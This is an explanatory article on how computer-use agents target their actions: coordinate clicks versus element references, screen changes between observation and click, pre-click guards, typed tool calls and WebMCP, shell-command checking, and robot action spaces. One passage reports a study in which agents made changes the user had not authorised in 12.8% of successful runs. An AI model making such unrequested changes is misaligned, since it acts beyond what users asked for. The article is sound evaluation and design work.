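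Some testing tools repair broken locators automatically by fuzzy matching. They compare many properties of the old element with those of every element on the new page and choose the most similar. Kluge (2025) reports that one such method, HybridSimilo, located 98.8% of elements whose ordinary locators had broken. If the developers have removed the original element, however, a tool that sets no minimum similarity would click a different one.

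### Three channels on one desktop

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, gave agents three channels for operating the same desktop. The programmatic channel uses code and command-line tools, the semantic channel uses the accessibility tree, and the visual channel uses screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The model chooses a channel at each step. The semantic channel accepts several actions in one call and returns a list of what changed. The interface checks targets and window layouts just before it sends any input.

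The researchers compared this design, Hybrid Computer Use, with CUA Driver, an open-source interface. OSWorld 1.0 consists of everyday desktop tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer workflows and gives partial credit for unfinished ones.

| Benchmark and model | Score, CUA Driver | Score, Hybrid Computer Use |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | 68.82% | 72.37% |
| OSWorld 1.0, GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% |
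| OSWorld 1.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% |
| OSWorld 1.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% |
| OSWorld 1.0, Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% |

CUA Driver also supports all three channels, so the table compares two hybrid designs rather than element references with coordinate clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's full-completion rate rose from 31.5% to 32.4%, a difference of one task. Gemini's large gain came mainly from tasks on which CUA Driver had used up its 100 steps, so efficiency explains much of it.

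With Claude Opus 5, Hybrid Computer Use scored 72.06% on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 35.19% of tasks in full. The official leaderboard lists 68.31% and 31.43% for the same model, at a higher cost. Most published OSWorld results come from agents that work with screenshots, so this comparison bears more directly on the choice between clicking coordinates and naming elements, but the agents also differed in their harness and their access to code.

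To find out what each part contributed, the researchers removed one at a time and ran GPT-5.4 three times on 361 tasks from OSWorld 1.0:

| Configuration | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.59% | 64.95–66.16% | 28.6 |
| No visual channel | 66.08% | 64.70–67.92% | 32.2 |
| No accessibility channel | 62.79% | 62.30–63.53% | 33.3 |
| No usage instructions | 64.00% | 62.84–65.33% | 33.5 |

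Without the accessibility channel, the score fell by 2.8 points, or about ten tasks, and it was lower in each of the three runs. Removing the visual channel changed the score by no more than the variation between runs, though the agent needed more steps. This is decent evidence that the accessibility channel helps, but removing it also took away the list of changes that follows each set of actions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of element references alone. The agent could also use code in every configuration, and an agent that had to do everything by clicking might lose much more.

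The usage instructions explain when to use each channel and how to write the commands. Adding them cut the share of desktop calls that the harness rejected for malformed arguments from 17.37% to 1.36%. The rejected calls were clean failures, and the score rose by only 1.6 points, in line with the small gains from preventing refused code edits. Failed actions and failed checks rose from 66 to 380, probably because the instructions led the agent to check its results far more often, so a developer who looked only at that count would wrongly conclude that the instructions had made the agent worse.

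Models given the same channels used them very differently. The accessibility channel accounted for 80% of GPT-5.4's desktop calls, 68% of Grok 4.7's and 51% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its desktop calls through the visual channel and still scored higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so a strong model can evidently do well with coordinates on these tasks. On about 30% of the tasks where the other three models used the visual channel, they used it only to look at the screen and carried out their desktop actions through the accessibility tree.

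Familiarity may explain some of these preferences. When the researchers gave both models mouse and keyboard commands in the style Claude uses, GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.0 points and Claude's rose by 0.8. Claude's gain is small and based on two runs of each version, but Claude also made about half as many errors of convention with these commands.

### Harmful clicks and wasted clicks

A test of clicking accuracy normally measures only whether the point falls inside the target. In an example from ConClick, the agent should click "Review details" on an invoice. Clicking "Pay now" instead may send money, while clicking the background probably does nothing, but each counts as one miss.

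Counting clicks on wrong elements separately from other misses can change which model looks safer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B hit the target more often than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.8% of attempts compared with 49.7%), but it also hit a wrong element more often (38.2% compared with 33.0%). Most of these wrong clicks may be harmless, such as opening the wrong menu, and the ConClick data don't show how many would have had lasting effects.

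Benchmarks that score whole tasks also hide differences between failures. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes phone agents that repeated the same action, such as a click at one coordinate, for 30 to 50 steps until they ran out of steps. In a case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent misread a detail on the screen and then placed an order that it couldn't reverse. A success rate counts each case as one failed task. The agent that placed the order clicked accurately but had made the wrong decision, so an element reference wouldn't have prevented the error.

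Studies of how agents recover from errors come a little closer to measuring consequences. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science software, includes a manual inspection of one model's runs. About 30% of the runs that used the screen had at least one misplaced click. The agent corrected itself in half of these and never recovered in the rest. In one run, repeated misclicks on toolbar icons had opened 19 data grids by the fortieth step, which cluttered the workspace and used up the remaining steps but apparently destroyed nothing.

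*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) starts agents from a point where an earlier agent has already gone wrong. The new agents completed the task in 43.1% of cases after a click on the wrong element, 42.6% after an action that changed nothing, and 35.2% after an inaccurate click or drag. They were therefore no less likely to complete the task after a click on the wrong element than after an action that changed nothing. However, these figures are weak evidence about harm, because an agent can finish its task without undoing the effects of the wrong click.

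Evaluators can score side effects directly. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends checking each run separately for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and penalising them according to severity. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks and counted changes that the user hadn't authorised. Of the runs that reached their goal, 12.8% also made such changes, which a success rate doesn't measure. These agents used tool calls, not clicks, so the results don't establish whether clicking by coordinates or by element reference is safer.

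## When the screen changes between looking and clicking

An agent can read the screen correctly and aim accurately but still click the wrong thing, because the screen may change before the click arrives. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. A moment after the page loads, an advertisement appears over part of the area a reader would click to continue. An agent that chose its target before the advertisement appeared still clicks the same point and ends up on the advertiser's page. A person would usually notice the advertisement and stop, but the agent is working from a still image and won't look again until it has clicked.

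The screen can change on its own as pages load in stages, notifications pop up and prices refresh. Line numbers in a file shift in a similar way, but only when someone edits the file.

### The observation-to-action gap

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks from OSWorld. The gap between a screenshot and the mouse or keyboard input based on it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Most of this is presumably the model's thinking time, so a slower model or longer reasoning would widen the gap.

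Suppose a screen changes at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is:

P(change) = 1 − e^(−t/60)

With a gap of 6.51 seconds between looking and clicking, about 10% of clicks land on a screen that has changed, compared with 0.17% when the gap is 0.1 seconds. Over a task with twenty clicks, the chance that at least one click lands on a changed screen is 89% with the longer gap and 3% with the shorter one.

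Most changes are harmless, though. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, recorded the screen continuously while an agent worked on 100 OSWorld tasks. The screen changed noticeably before 17.4% of the agent's steps, but the area around the target changed before only 1.2% of the actions that had a target. On a set of live web pages, including dashboards, carousels and games, that figure was 15.9% with the system's pre-click check switched off. The delay between looking and clicking is therefore a much larger source of error on pages that update themselves than in ordinary office software.

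### Four events and four timing failures

A slow response can fail for several reasons, depending on the order of four events. Chen and Wang (2026) separate these events in *One Step, Four Clocks*: the environment changes, an observation reaches the agent, the agent's decision becomes final, and the application receives the action.

| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Watching the screen between steps |
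| Stale | A newer observation arrives before the decision is final, but the agent acts on an older one | Letting new observations change the pending action |
| Invalidated | The action is right when the decision becomes final and wrong when the application receives it | Delivering the action faster |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Responding faster overall |

A single figure for response time doesn't show these differences. In two of Chen and Wang's runs, a click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation it was based on, and the notification the agent meant to click had already disappeared. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent's decision was final, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the decision was final, but the agent's latest image still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent image.

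The usual agent loop takes one screenshot per step, so the agent can miss evidence that appears between screenshots. In *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, Li and Shi (2026) added a layer that also captures these changes. They report that with it, agents could solve most tasks that had been nearly impossible from screenshots alone. Su and colleagues didn't see that benefit when they ran the layer on 49 tasks from the same benchmark, where the agent solved 37.4% with it and 39.5% without. But they had removed the list of page elements that the layer normally supplies, and they left out the tasks that need sound.

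To study timing failures under control, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks. In these tasks a notification disappears, a balloon drifts, a login code expires, a banner pushes a button down the page, or a trading signal flips from buy to sell. The agent does each task under three conditions:

- **Paused:** the task stands still until the agent acts.
- **Replay:** the agent receives the same changing images as in Live, at the same times, but an action counts as correct if it was right for the first image.
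- **Live:** the task keeps moving, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

One agent, which plans each step and then locates the target separately, succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. It received the same images at the same times in both conditions, so the moving images don't explain the difference. Most of its failures in Live came from actions that would have worked if the task had paused until the agent acted.

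Some of these failures happen because the agent acts too late. An agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B always clicked the notification correctly in Paused and Replay but never succeeded in Live, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted four. In the Moving Balloon task, the agent met the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100% in Replay to 0% in Live because it clicked where the balloon had been.

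Chen and Wang then kept the model call and all the timings the same and changed only which image supplied the click's coordinates. When the target moved at 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks aimed with the first image always missed, and clicks aimed with the latest image before the decision became final always hit. An outdated position can therefore account for the entire failure, but because they designed the task to isolate this cause, the result doesn't measure how often agents meet moving targets.

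### Refuse, rebind or decide afresh

A harness that detects that the screen has changed can refuse the click and have the agent look again. It can also rebind the click, which means finding the same element and clicking it in its new place, or have the model decide again whether to click.

Refusing produces a clean failure and costs at least one more model call. Rebinding is almost free. In Chen and Wang's system it took about a thousandth of a second, while running the model again added up to 6.1 seconds. They compared rebinding with a fresh decision and with doing nothing, using Qwen3.8-27B and 100 trials per cell:

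| What changes while the model is thinking | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update the pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
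| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works when the screen changes once and then stays still, but if the balloon keeps drifting, the new click can also be out of date. At 2 pixels per second, a second call turned complete success into complete failure. The extra delay, which Chen and Wang blame, can't be the whole explanation. The new click is based on a newer image, so a second call as fast as the first should miss by no more than the first did. Perhaps the second call was slower, or the click arrived after the deadline.

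Their updates also relied on code written for each task, such as code that finds the balloon. Element references are a more general way to rebind, because the browser looks up the element's position at the moment of the click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. When the layout shifted, agents that clicked by coordinates hit the wrong thing. Agents that named elements often still reached the right one, and if the element had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of landing on another element.

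One of the ten agents, Midscene, reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed on shifted layouts too. This suggests the protection comes from how the command specifies its target rather than from what the agent can see, though the evidence is from only one agent.

### When the button stays and its meaning changes

Rebinding is safe only if the reason for the click still holds. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent decides to buy based on a page showing $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is thinking. The Buy button keeps the same position, name and identifier, so a click by coordinates or by element reference still hits it, and the agent buys a ticket over the user's limit.

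The click reaches the intended button, but the decision behind it is out of date. The same problem occurs when an agent replaces a function by name after a colleague has fixed a bug inside it. Jiang and colleagues found that agents of every design failed when values changed like this. Updating the pending action doesn't help with Chen and Wang's trading signal either, because once "buy" has become "sell", moving the click can't make it right, and the model has to decide again.

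The agent has to specify that the price matters. If its command included the condition, as in "click Buy if the price still reads $500", the harness could check it before clicking. The click would then work much like an edit that quotes the old text. In Hybrid Computer Use, the interface from Wang and colleagues, an agent could already do this by adding a waiting step that looks for "$500" before the click. The researchers didn't test waiting steps for this purpose.

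### Checking elements and windows before each input

Hybrid Computer Use has two guards, one for each way of naming a target. If the agent names an element, the harness follows these steps just before acting:

1. Look up the element on the live desktop.
2. If it is missing or ambiguous, or if a different element has replaced it, refuse.
3. If the element can't currently perform the requested operation, refuse.
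4. Otherwise, perform the operation.

The guard never redirects an action to an element with a similar name. That makes it stricter than the repair tools for website tests.

If the agent gives coordinates, the harness can't check an element's identity, so it checks the windows. When it takes a screenshot, it records the size of the desktop, the visible windows, their stacking order and which one is active. Before a click, it compares these with the current state, including which window lies under the target point. If anything differs, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. In a recorded run in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, this check blocked a group of actions. The agent worked out new coordinates from the new screenshot, and its next seven actions passed the check.

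The guards also protect an agent from its own actions. An agent may use an element reference to open a dialog and then click a point it chose from an earlier screenshot. The dialog now covers that point, so the window check blocks the click. When the agent sends several actions together, a failed check also cancels the later ones.

The window check doesn't detect changes inside a window. If a banner loads on a web page and pushes a button down, the windows stay the same, so a click by coordinates passes the check and lands on the banner. The element check handles that case, but it doesn't detect a change in the ticket price, because the Buy button is still the same element.

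In three runs of 361 OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 desktop calls ended in an error caused by outdated state, or about one error for every twelve task attempts. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of those actions would have hit the wrong target, or how many misdirected clicks got past the guards. Both numbers are plausibly low, since little on an OSWorld desktop changes by itself.

### Comparing two screenshots

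Xu's check, which needs no information about elements, has the harness take a second screenshot just before the click and compare it with the one the agent saw. The harness blocks the click if the 160-by-160-pixel square around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed, or if a new window has opened with a word such as "warning" in its title.

Xu designed the check to guard against deliberate interference, since anyone able to change the screen during the gap could misdirect a click. In trials with Claude Opus 4.6, the check caught the change in all 180 cases where something visible changed. In the 45 trials where the change left no visual trace, it blocked only once, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser.

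The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without interference. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. The desktop was also nearly static, with less than 0.05% of its pixels changing per second.

Su and colleagues ran Xu's check on live web pages, where it blocked clicks because of harmless refreshes. The agent's overall success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. This drop is weak evidence against the check, because the researchers' own version of the ordinary loop, which has no check, also scored 33.3% in a separate set of runs. But on dashboards, which refresh constantly, success fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, which fits the explanation that the check doesn't distinguish refreshes from changes that matter.

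On OSWorld, the same check blocked 3.5 clicks per 100 steps and barely changed the success rate. Since the target area rarely changed on those tasks, most of the blocked clicks would probably have been fine.

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, replaces the pixel comparison with a small model that monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether the target is still there and whether something now covers it. In one game, the agent had to click a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded that click, which would have hit an orange square, and the agent's next click was correct. NightWatch can also interrupt the main model while it is reasoning if a dialog or an error appears, so the agent can start again sooner instead of finishing an outdated plan.

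On the live pages, the agent solved 44.2% of tasks with NightWatch and 36.1% without the check before each click. Without the check, the target area had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions, up from 3.6%. The second comparison is more direct evidence because it measures what the check is supposed to prevent.

NightWatch discards at most two clicks per step, so that a constantly changing page can't stall the agent. Presumably the third click goes through unchecked. That is reasonable in a game, but for a payment, stopping to ask the user would be safer.

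### The gap that remains

All these guards leave some time between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues built one that records changes to a page's content and layout while the model is thinking, and cancels the action if there are any. Unlike the element check in Hybrid Computer Use, it would detect the new ticket price, but it would also cancel every click on a page with a running counter. They estimate that it cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. A change within that time still goes undetected.

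The remaining gap between the check and the click also depends on the setup. Xu measured less than 0.1 seconds for the screenshot check, while Su and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per checked click. If the second screenshot were 1.4 seconds old at the time of the click, about 2.3% of clicks would land on a screen that had changed since that screenshot, instead of 0.17%, in the example where the screen changes once a minute.

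A harness can't close the gap completely, because browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program checks it and clicks. The application can close it by making the check and the action a single step. For example, a shop's server could reject any order with an outdated price.

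## Tool calls with typed arguments, shell commands and code as actions

A shop's server can reject an order with an outdated price only if the order states the price the agent saw. A tool call can include that price, unlike a mouse click, because the tool's developer decides which arguments the agent must supply. Agents also act by typing shell commands and writing short programs, but software can check much less about these actions in advance.

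### What a typed tool call contains

Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates typed calls with a booking page. The page declares a tool named `bookSlot`, with a one-line description and a schema that lists each argument and its type. The tool requires four text arguments, `date`, `time`, `name` and `email`, and `date` and `email` must follow a set format. To book, the agent sends the tool's name with values such as "2026-05-19" and "14:00" and doesn't have to find a button.

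Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for discovering and calling tools. *MCP-Eco* (2026) points out that a model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions and schemas, so a badly written description can change what the agent does.

A validator compares each call with the schema before anything runs. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, the validator checks that:

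- every required argument is present and no unknown one is
- each value has the declared type
- numbers lie between the minimum and maximum
- a value with a fixed list of options is on that list, and text has the right length and pattern

If a call breaks a rule, the agent gets an error message about it, so these mistakes end as clean failures.

A harness can also stop the model from writing a malformed call. A model produces text by scoring every possible next token and picking one. In constrained decoding, the harness blocks the tokens that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. If `shipping` must be "Express" or "Standard" and the model has written "E", it can only go on to complete "Express". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two methods. One turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states that each allow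 only certain next tokens. The other compiles the schema into a grammar and uses it to mark every token as allowed or forbidden.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a call. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. The constraint made more calls well formed but didn't make them more accurate. It had no effect on Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote well-formed calls.

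Required arguments can even do some harm. If the user never gave an email address, a model that has started a constrained `bookSlot` call can't leave the address out, so it may invent one. If the model could leave it out, the resulting error might prompt it to ask the user. Google (2026) discusses a similar case in its advice to web developers, where an agent picks the wrong honorific on a form. It suggests making the field optional and having the agent ask the user.

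### The right type and the wrong record

Suppose a shop gives its agent a tool called `refund` that takes one argument, a whole number called `order`. Rosa Lindt asks for a refund on order 1043, and the agent sends `refund(order=1034)`. The number has the right type and order 1034 exists, so the call passes both schema validation and a lookup of the order. The shop refunds a different customer, and the tool returns a success message.

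A check digit would catch this. It is an extra digit that the shop computes from the others and adds to the end of the order number. Payment cards use the Luhn method, which doubles every second digit, starting with the last one before the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The check digit brings the sum to a multiple of 10. For 1043 the sum is 1 + 0 + 4 + 6 = 11, so the check digit is 9 and the full number is 10439. If the agent swaps the 4 and the 3, it sends 10349. The sum is now 1 + 0 + 3 + 8 + 9 = 21, which is not a multiple of 10, so the tool rejects the number.

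The Luhn method catches any error in a single digit and any swap of neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90. It doesn't catch an agent copying a real order number from the wrong row of a list, because that number's check digit is correct. This mistake may well be more common than a mistyped digit if tool calls resemble clicks, since most missed clicks landed on another real control.

A second argument covers that case. The agent sends `refund(order=10348, customer="Rosa Lindt")`, and the tool looks up the order and refuses the refund if the order belongs to anyone else. The tool now checks the call against the current state, like the compare-and-set in an edit that quotes the old text.

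| Mistake in the call | Schema | Check digit | Expected customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number missing, or words instead of a number | refused | not reached | not reached |
| Two digits swapped | passes | refused | refused if the order is someone else's |
| Number of another customer's order | passes | passes | refused |
| Number of another order by the same customer | passes | passes | passes |
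| Right order, but no refund is due | passes | passes | passes |

The comparison works only if the agent gets the name from somewhere other than the order. If it looks up order 10348 by mistake and copies the name it finds there, the two arguments match and the refund goes through. The name should come from the customer's message or account. Including an expected amount would help distinguish two orders by the same person.

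New values can be wrong in the same undetectable way. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) gives an example in which a model set an alarm for 15:00 instead of 17:00, both valid times. Four other models then scored the two values. Without a reference answer, two accepted both times, one accepted only the right time, and one accepted only the wrong one. With a reference, all four scored both correctly. This is a single example, but it shows why a second model can't simply replace the missing check.

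Better argument types can expose some of these errors. Google recommends `shipping="Express"` over `shipping_id=1`. If the agent writes 2 instead of 1, the parcel goes by another method, whereas a misspelt "Express" matches no option. Google also advises against making the model do arithmetic. For instance, a tool should accept "11:00 to 15:00" instead of asking for the length in minutes.

### State that the command leaves out

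Even correct arguments may not determine a tool call's target. In 2024, Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative paths, which depend on a working directory that the command does not state. Requiring full paths put the folder in the command, so the path could be resolved without the working directory.

Commands can depend on other session state besides the working directory. A database command applies to whichever database the session has selected, and a Git command usually applies to the current branch. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT's calls to a web page's tools use the page's current state and the user's signed-in session. If the browser is still signed in to a colleague's account, a call to add something to the cart looks the same as it would in the right account. If the tool required an `account` argument, the page could reject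 a call that named a different account from the one signed in.

Shell commands depend heavily on state such as the current folder. Some harnesses keep one shell open, so a change of folder applies to later commands. Others start a new shell for every command. There, if a model changes folder in one command and writes the next as though the change had lasted, the second command will run in the wrong folder.

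### Checking a shell command before it runs

A shell command is a line of text for the operating system, such as `grep -rn keep_days config`, which searches a folder for a phrase. Each program has its own options, and no common schema describes them. Althoubi tested how many bad commands a simple checker could still catch before they run.

The test had 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. The 1,986 valid commands came from tldr, a hand-maintained collection of examples. The rest were broken versions, split equally among four errors: a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, an invalid long option (a word after two dashes) and an invalid short option (a letter after one dash). The checker has the shell parse the command without running it, looks up the program's name, and searches the program's help text for each option.

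| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program name | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program name and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms were real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Many involved one dash followed by several letters, as in `-rn`, which can be one option or several run together. Skipping these didn't make the checker miss any more broken commands in the test, but none of the broken commands contained one, so the test couldn't have revealed such misses.

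Syntax and program-name checks caught exactly half of the errors because two of the four equal groups were errors of those kinds. Althoubi describes the labels as independent of the checker, but used the same two commands, `bash -n` and `which`, to confirm these errors and to detect them, so the checker was bound to catch them all. In real use, the share caught would depend on which mistakes a model makes.

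False alarms would also matter more in real use, because four in five test commands were invalid, while none of the 42 commands Althoubi collected from a Claude model were invalid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the full checker would catch about 19 of the 20 invalid ones and reject 98 of the 980 valid ones, so about five in six rejections would be mistaken. Althoubi's proposed guard blocks a command only for problems with its syntax or program name and gives a warning for suspect options, which seems right given those numbers. It takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command once it has read a program's help text.

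The shell itself reports most of these errors, so checking a line before running it helps most when the line contains several commands. Given `mv report.txt old; pyhton build.py`, the shell moves the file and then fails on the misspelt `pyhton`. A checker that first looks up every program name can reject the whole line before the shell moves the file.

A valid command can still do damage. `cp settings.ini settings.bak` saves a backup of the settings, and `cp settings.bak settings.ini` overwrites the current settings with the old ones. Both lines have correct syntax and name a real program, so a checker that tests only those two things would accept either one, regardless of which the agent needed. `cp` distinguishes the two files only by their order, so a typed tool with arguments named `source` and `destination` would probably make the swap rarer, though its schema would still accept the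 swapped version.

### Six interfaces for the same work

A harness can wrap common shell operations in small typed tools. Xu and colleagues included such tools in a study of coding agents that covered six interfaces and 11,700 runs. One agent had only a shell. Four others had the shell plus one addition: tools to search, view, replace and create; a plain-language search; a list for tracking hypotheses; or a scratchpad for notes. The sixth wrote Python programs instead.

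The hypothesis list and scratchpad changed little. With success rates similar across the interfaces, the main difference was in consistency, which the researchers measured with pass^k, the estimated chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, then:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With ten attempts and k = 9, an issue scores 1 if all ten succeeded, 0.1 if nine did, and 0 otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all issues.

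The weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, rose from a pass^9 of 0.020 to 0.094 with the dedicated tools, which is roughly a change from solving one of the 65 issues every time to solving six. These numbers are small, but the score still rose from 0.027 to 0.087 when the researchers ran 30 attempts per issue.

They also counted the same model's errors per attempt:

| Error | Shell only | With dedicated tools |
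|---|---|---|
| Edit that broke the program | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Malformed command | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Wrong target, such as a missing file or the wrong working directory | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Xu and colleagues suspect that wrong targets rose only because the tools made these mistakes visible. A dedicated tool checks its arguments strictly, whereas a shell command with a bad target may do part of the job or nothing without reporting an error. The tools may therefore have turned some unreported errors into clean failures, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

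With the dedicated tools, the stronger models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used 20% more input tokens, because they often combine several operations in one shell command and had to split these into separate calls. Qwen3Coder-30B, which combines operations less often and made fewer errors with the tools, used 32% fewer input tokens.

### Programs as actions

The agents that wrote Python needed the fewest steps. The study's headline figure is 41.6% fewer than with the shell alone, though its averages for the three models imply reductions of 40%, 28% and 31%. Fewer steps also lower the bill, because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step. If two attempts produce the same total amount of text, the one with half as many steps needs roughly half the input tokens. The study's headline reduction in tokens was 56.3%.

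Python didn't make the agents more consistent. Pass^9 fell from 0.020 to 0.002 for Qwen3Coder-30B and from 0.266 to 0.249 for Kimi K2.5, and was unchanged for Sonnet 4.5. So a weak model seems better off with small dedicated tools, while a strong one can save steps by writing programs with little loss of reliability.

A program can also prevent some misdirected actions, because it can loop over records, test conditions and pass results from one operation to the next. If an order number goes straight from a database query to `refund`, the model doesn't have to write it out and so can't miscopy it. The program can act on a value milliseconds after reading it, rather than seconds, which leaves less time for the value to change.

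The price is that the model commits to every action in the program before seeing the result of any. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund everyone whose delivery was late in November, and the agent writes:

```python
for order in late_orders("2026-11"):
    refund(order.id)
```

If `late_orders` selects by order date and the user meant delivery date, the loop refunds some customers who aren't owed a refund and misses some who are. If each refund were a separate call, the agent or a person approving the calls could have noticed the mistake after the first few, but here one command issues all the refunds.

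The program can also stop midway. If the list has 40 orders and each refund has an independent 1% chance of a network error that halts the program, it finishes only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). If it stops on the seventeenth order, the agent receives an error, just as it would if the program had failed before issuing any refunds, but 16 customers already have their money. If the agent then reruns the program, it refunds them again.

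Before refunding any orders, the program can print the list for the agent or a person to review, and it can also check every order. Most usefully, the harness can put the checks inside `refund` itself, so that the function rejects an order that already has a refund or belongs to the wrong customer. Those checks then run on every pass through the loop, however the agent wrote it, and make it safe to run the program again.

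### Typed tools on servers and on web pages

*Ads for Agents* (2026), a survey of advertising in agent tools, covers 1,179,788 typed tools on 98,542 open MCP servers. Of the tools the researchers called, 60.3% returned at least one usable result. The researchers' automated calls may have caused some of the failures, but an agent can't assume that a declared tool works.

Ordinary web pages offer far fewer tools. WebMCP, the proposal behind the booking example, would let a page declare tools in its code or by labelling its existing forms. An agent in the browser could then call them while the user watches. In October, Google (2026) still described WebMCP as a proposed standard, with a public trial starting in Chrome 149. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) had estimated in May that the trial would run to version 156 and that the feature would ship in 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave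 17 November 2026 as the end date of a trial in Edge. ChatGPT's desktop app already uses WebMCP tools in its built-in browser.

WebMCP's design has been unstable, with several commands removed or replaced during the year, according to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026). June minutes from the W3C (2026), which sets web standards, record plans to move the proposal from a community group to a formal working group. In early November the proposal was still a community draft, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*.

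Few sites had adopted WebMCP by the summer. Lumar, a company that assesses websites, cites another firm's July survey that found almost no use outside demonstrations. That finding may be out of date, since OpenAI and Google promoted WebMCP heavily in September. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, has also released a preview of a WebMCP feature that site owners can switch on without writing code. As Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, the feature mostly passes on tools from a site's existing MCP server, so a site without one gains little beyond tools that read image credentials.

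Apple's Safari team formally opposed the proposal in June, as Grigsby (2026) reports in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team argues that if agents find a page's controls hard to use, developers should improve the page's ordinary markup, which would also help people who use screen readers. The team adds, in the response quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, that an agent would still choose a tool by its name and description, with no guarantee that the tool behaves as described.

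That second objection is sound. A tool called `saveDraft` that deletes the draft is no safer than a delete button labeled "Save". Also, if a site declares each action twice, once for people and once for agents, the two versions can diverge when the site changes. But a tool's schema can include fields for an expected price or customer name, which a button click doesn't carry, however good the button's label. Google says declared tools are more reliable than clicking, though its guide gives no error rates for either.

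## How robots are told to move: positions, increments and forces

A tool call can include a customer's name or an expected price, which software can check before the call runs. A command to a robot arm usually contains only numbers, such as a distance in centimetres, with no mention of the cup or door handle the arm should reach. Nearly every robot command is therefore a positional reference. Engineers must still choose what the numbers measure, what point they are measured from and how hard the arm pushes against an obstacle. Those choices affect how a small error grows and how much harm it does.

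### From a camera image to a moving arm

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. In recent work it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and the arm's joint angles and outputs actions. A second program, the controller, turns the actions into motor torques and runs much faster. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the policies sent 20 actions a second to a controller that updated the torques 500 times a second.

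Roboticists call the set of possible actions the action space. *SPACE* (2026) lists four common ones, which combine two choices. Here is what each might send to an arm whose elbow is at 88° and whose hand is 39 cm from its base:

| | Absolute target | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | elbow to 90° | elbow by 2° |
| Hand pose | hand to 40 cm | hand forward by 1 cm |

A policy can command a robot arm by specifying joint angles or a hand pose, meaning the hand's position and orientation. Hand poses are easier to relate to camera images, which show where objects are. But software must then calculate the joint angles that produce each pose, and near some arm postures a small hand movement requires a large, sudden joint movement. Joint commands avoid this calculation, but the policy has to learn the arm's geometry.

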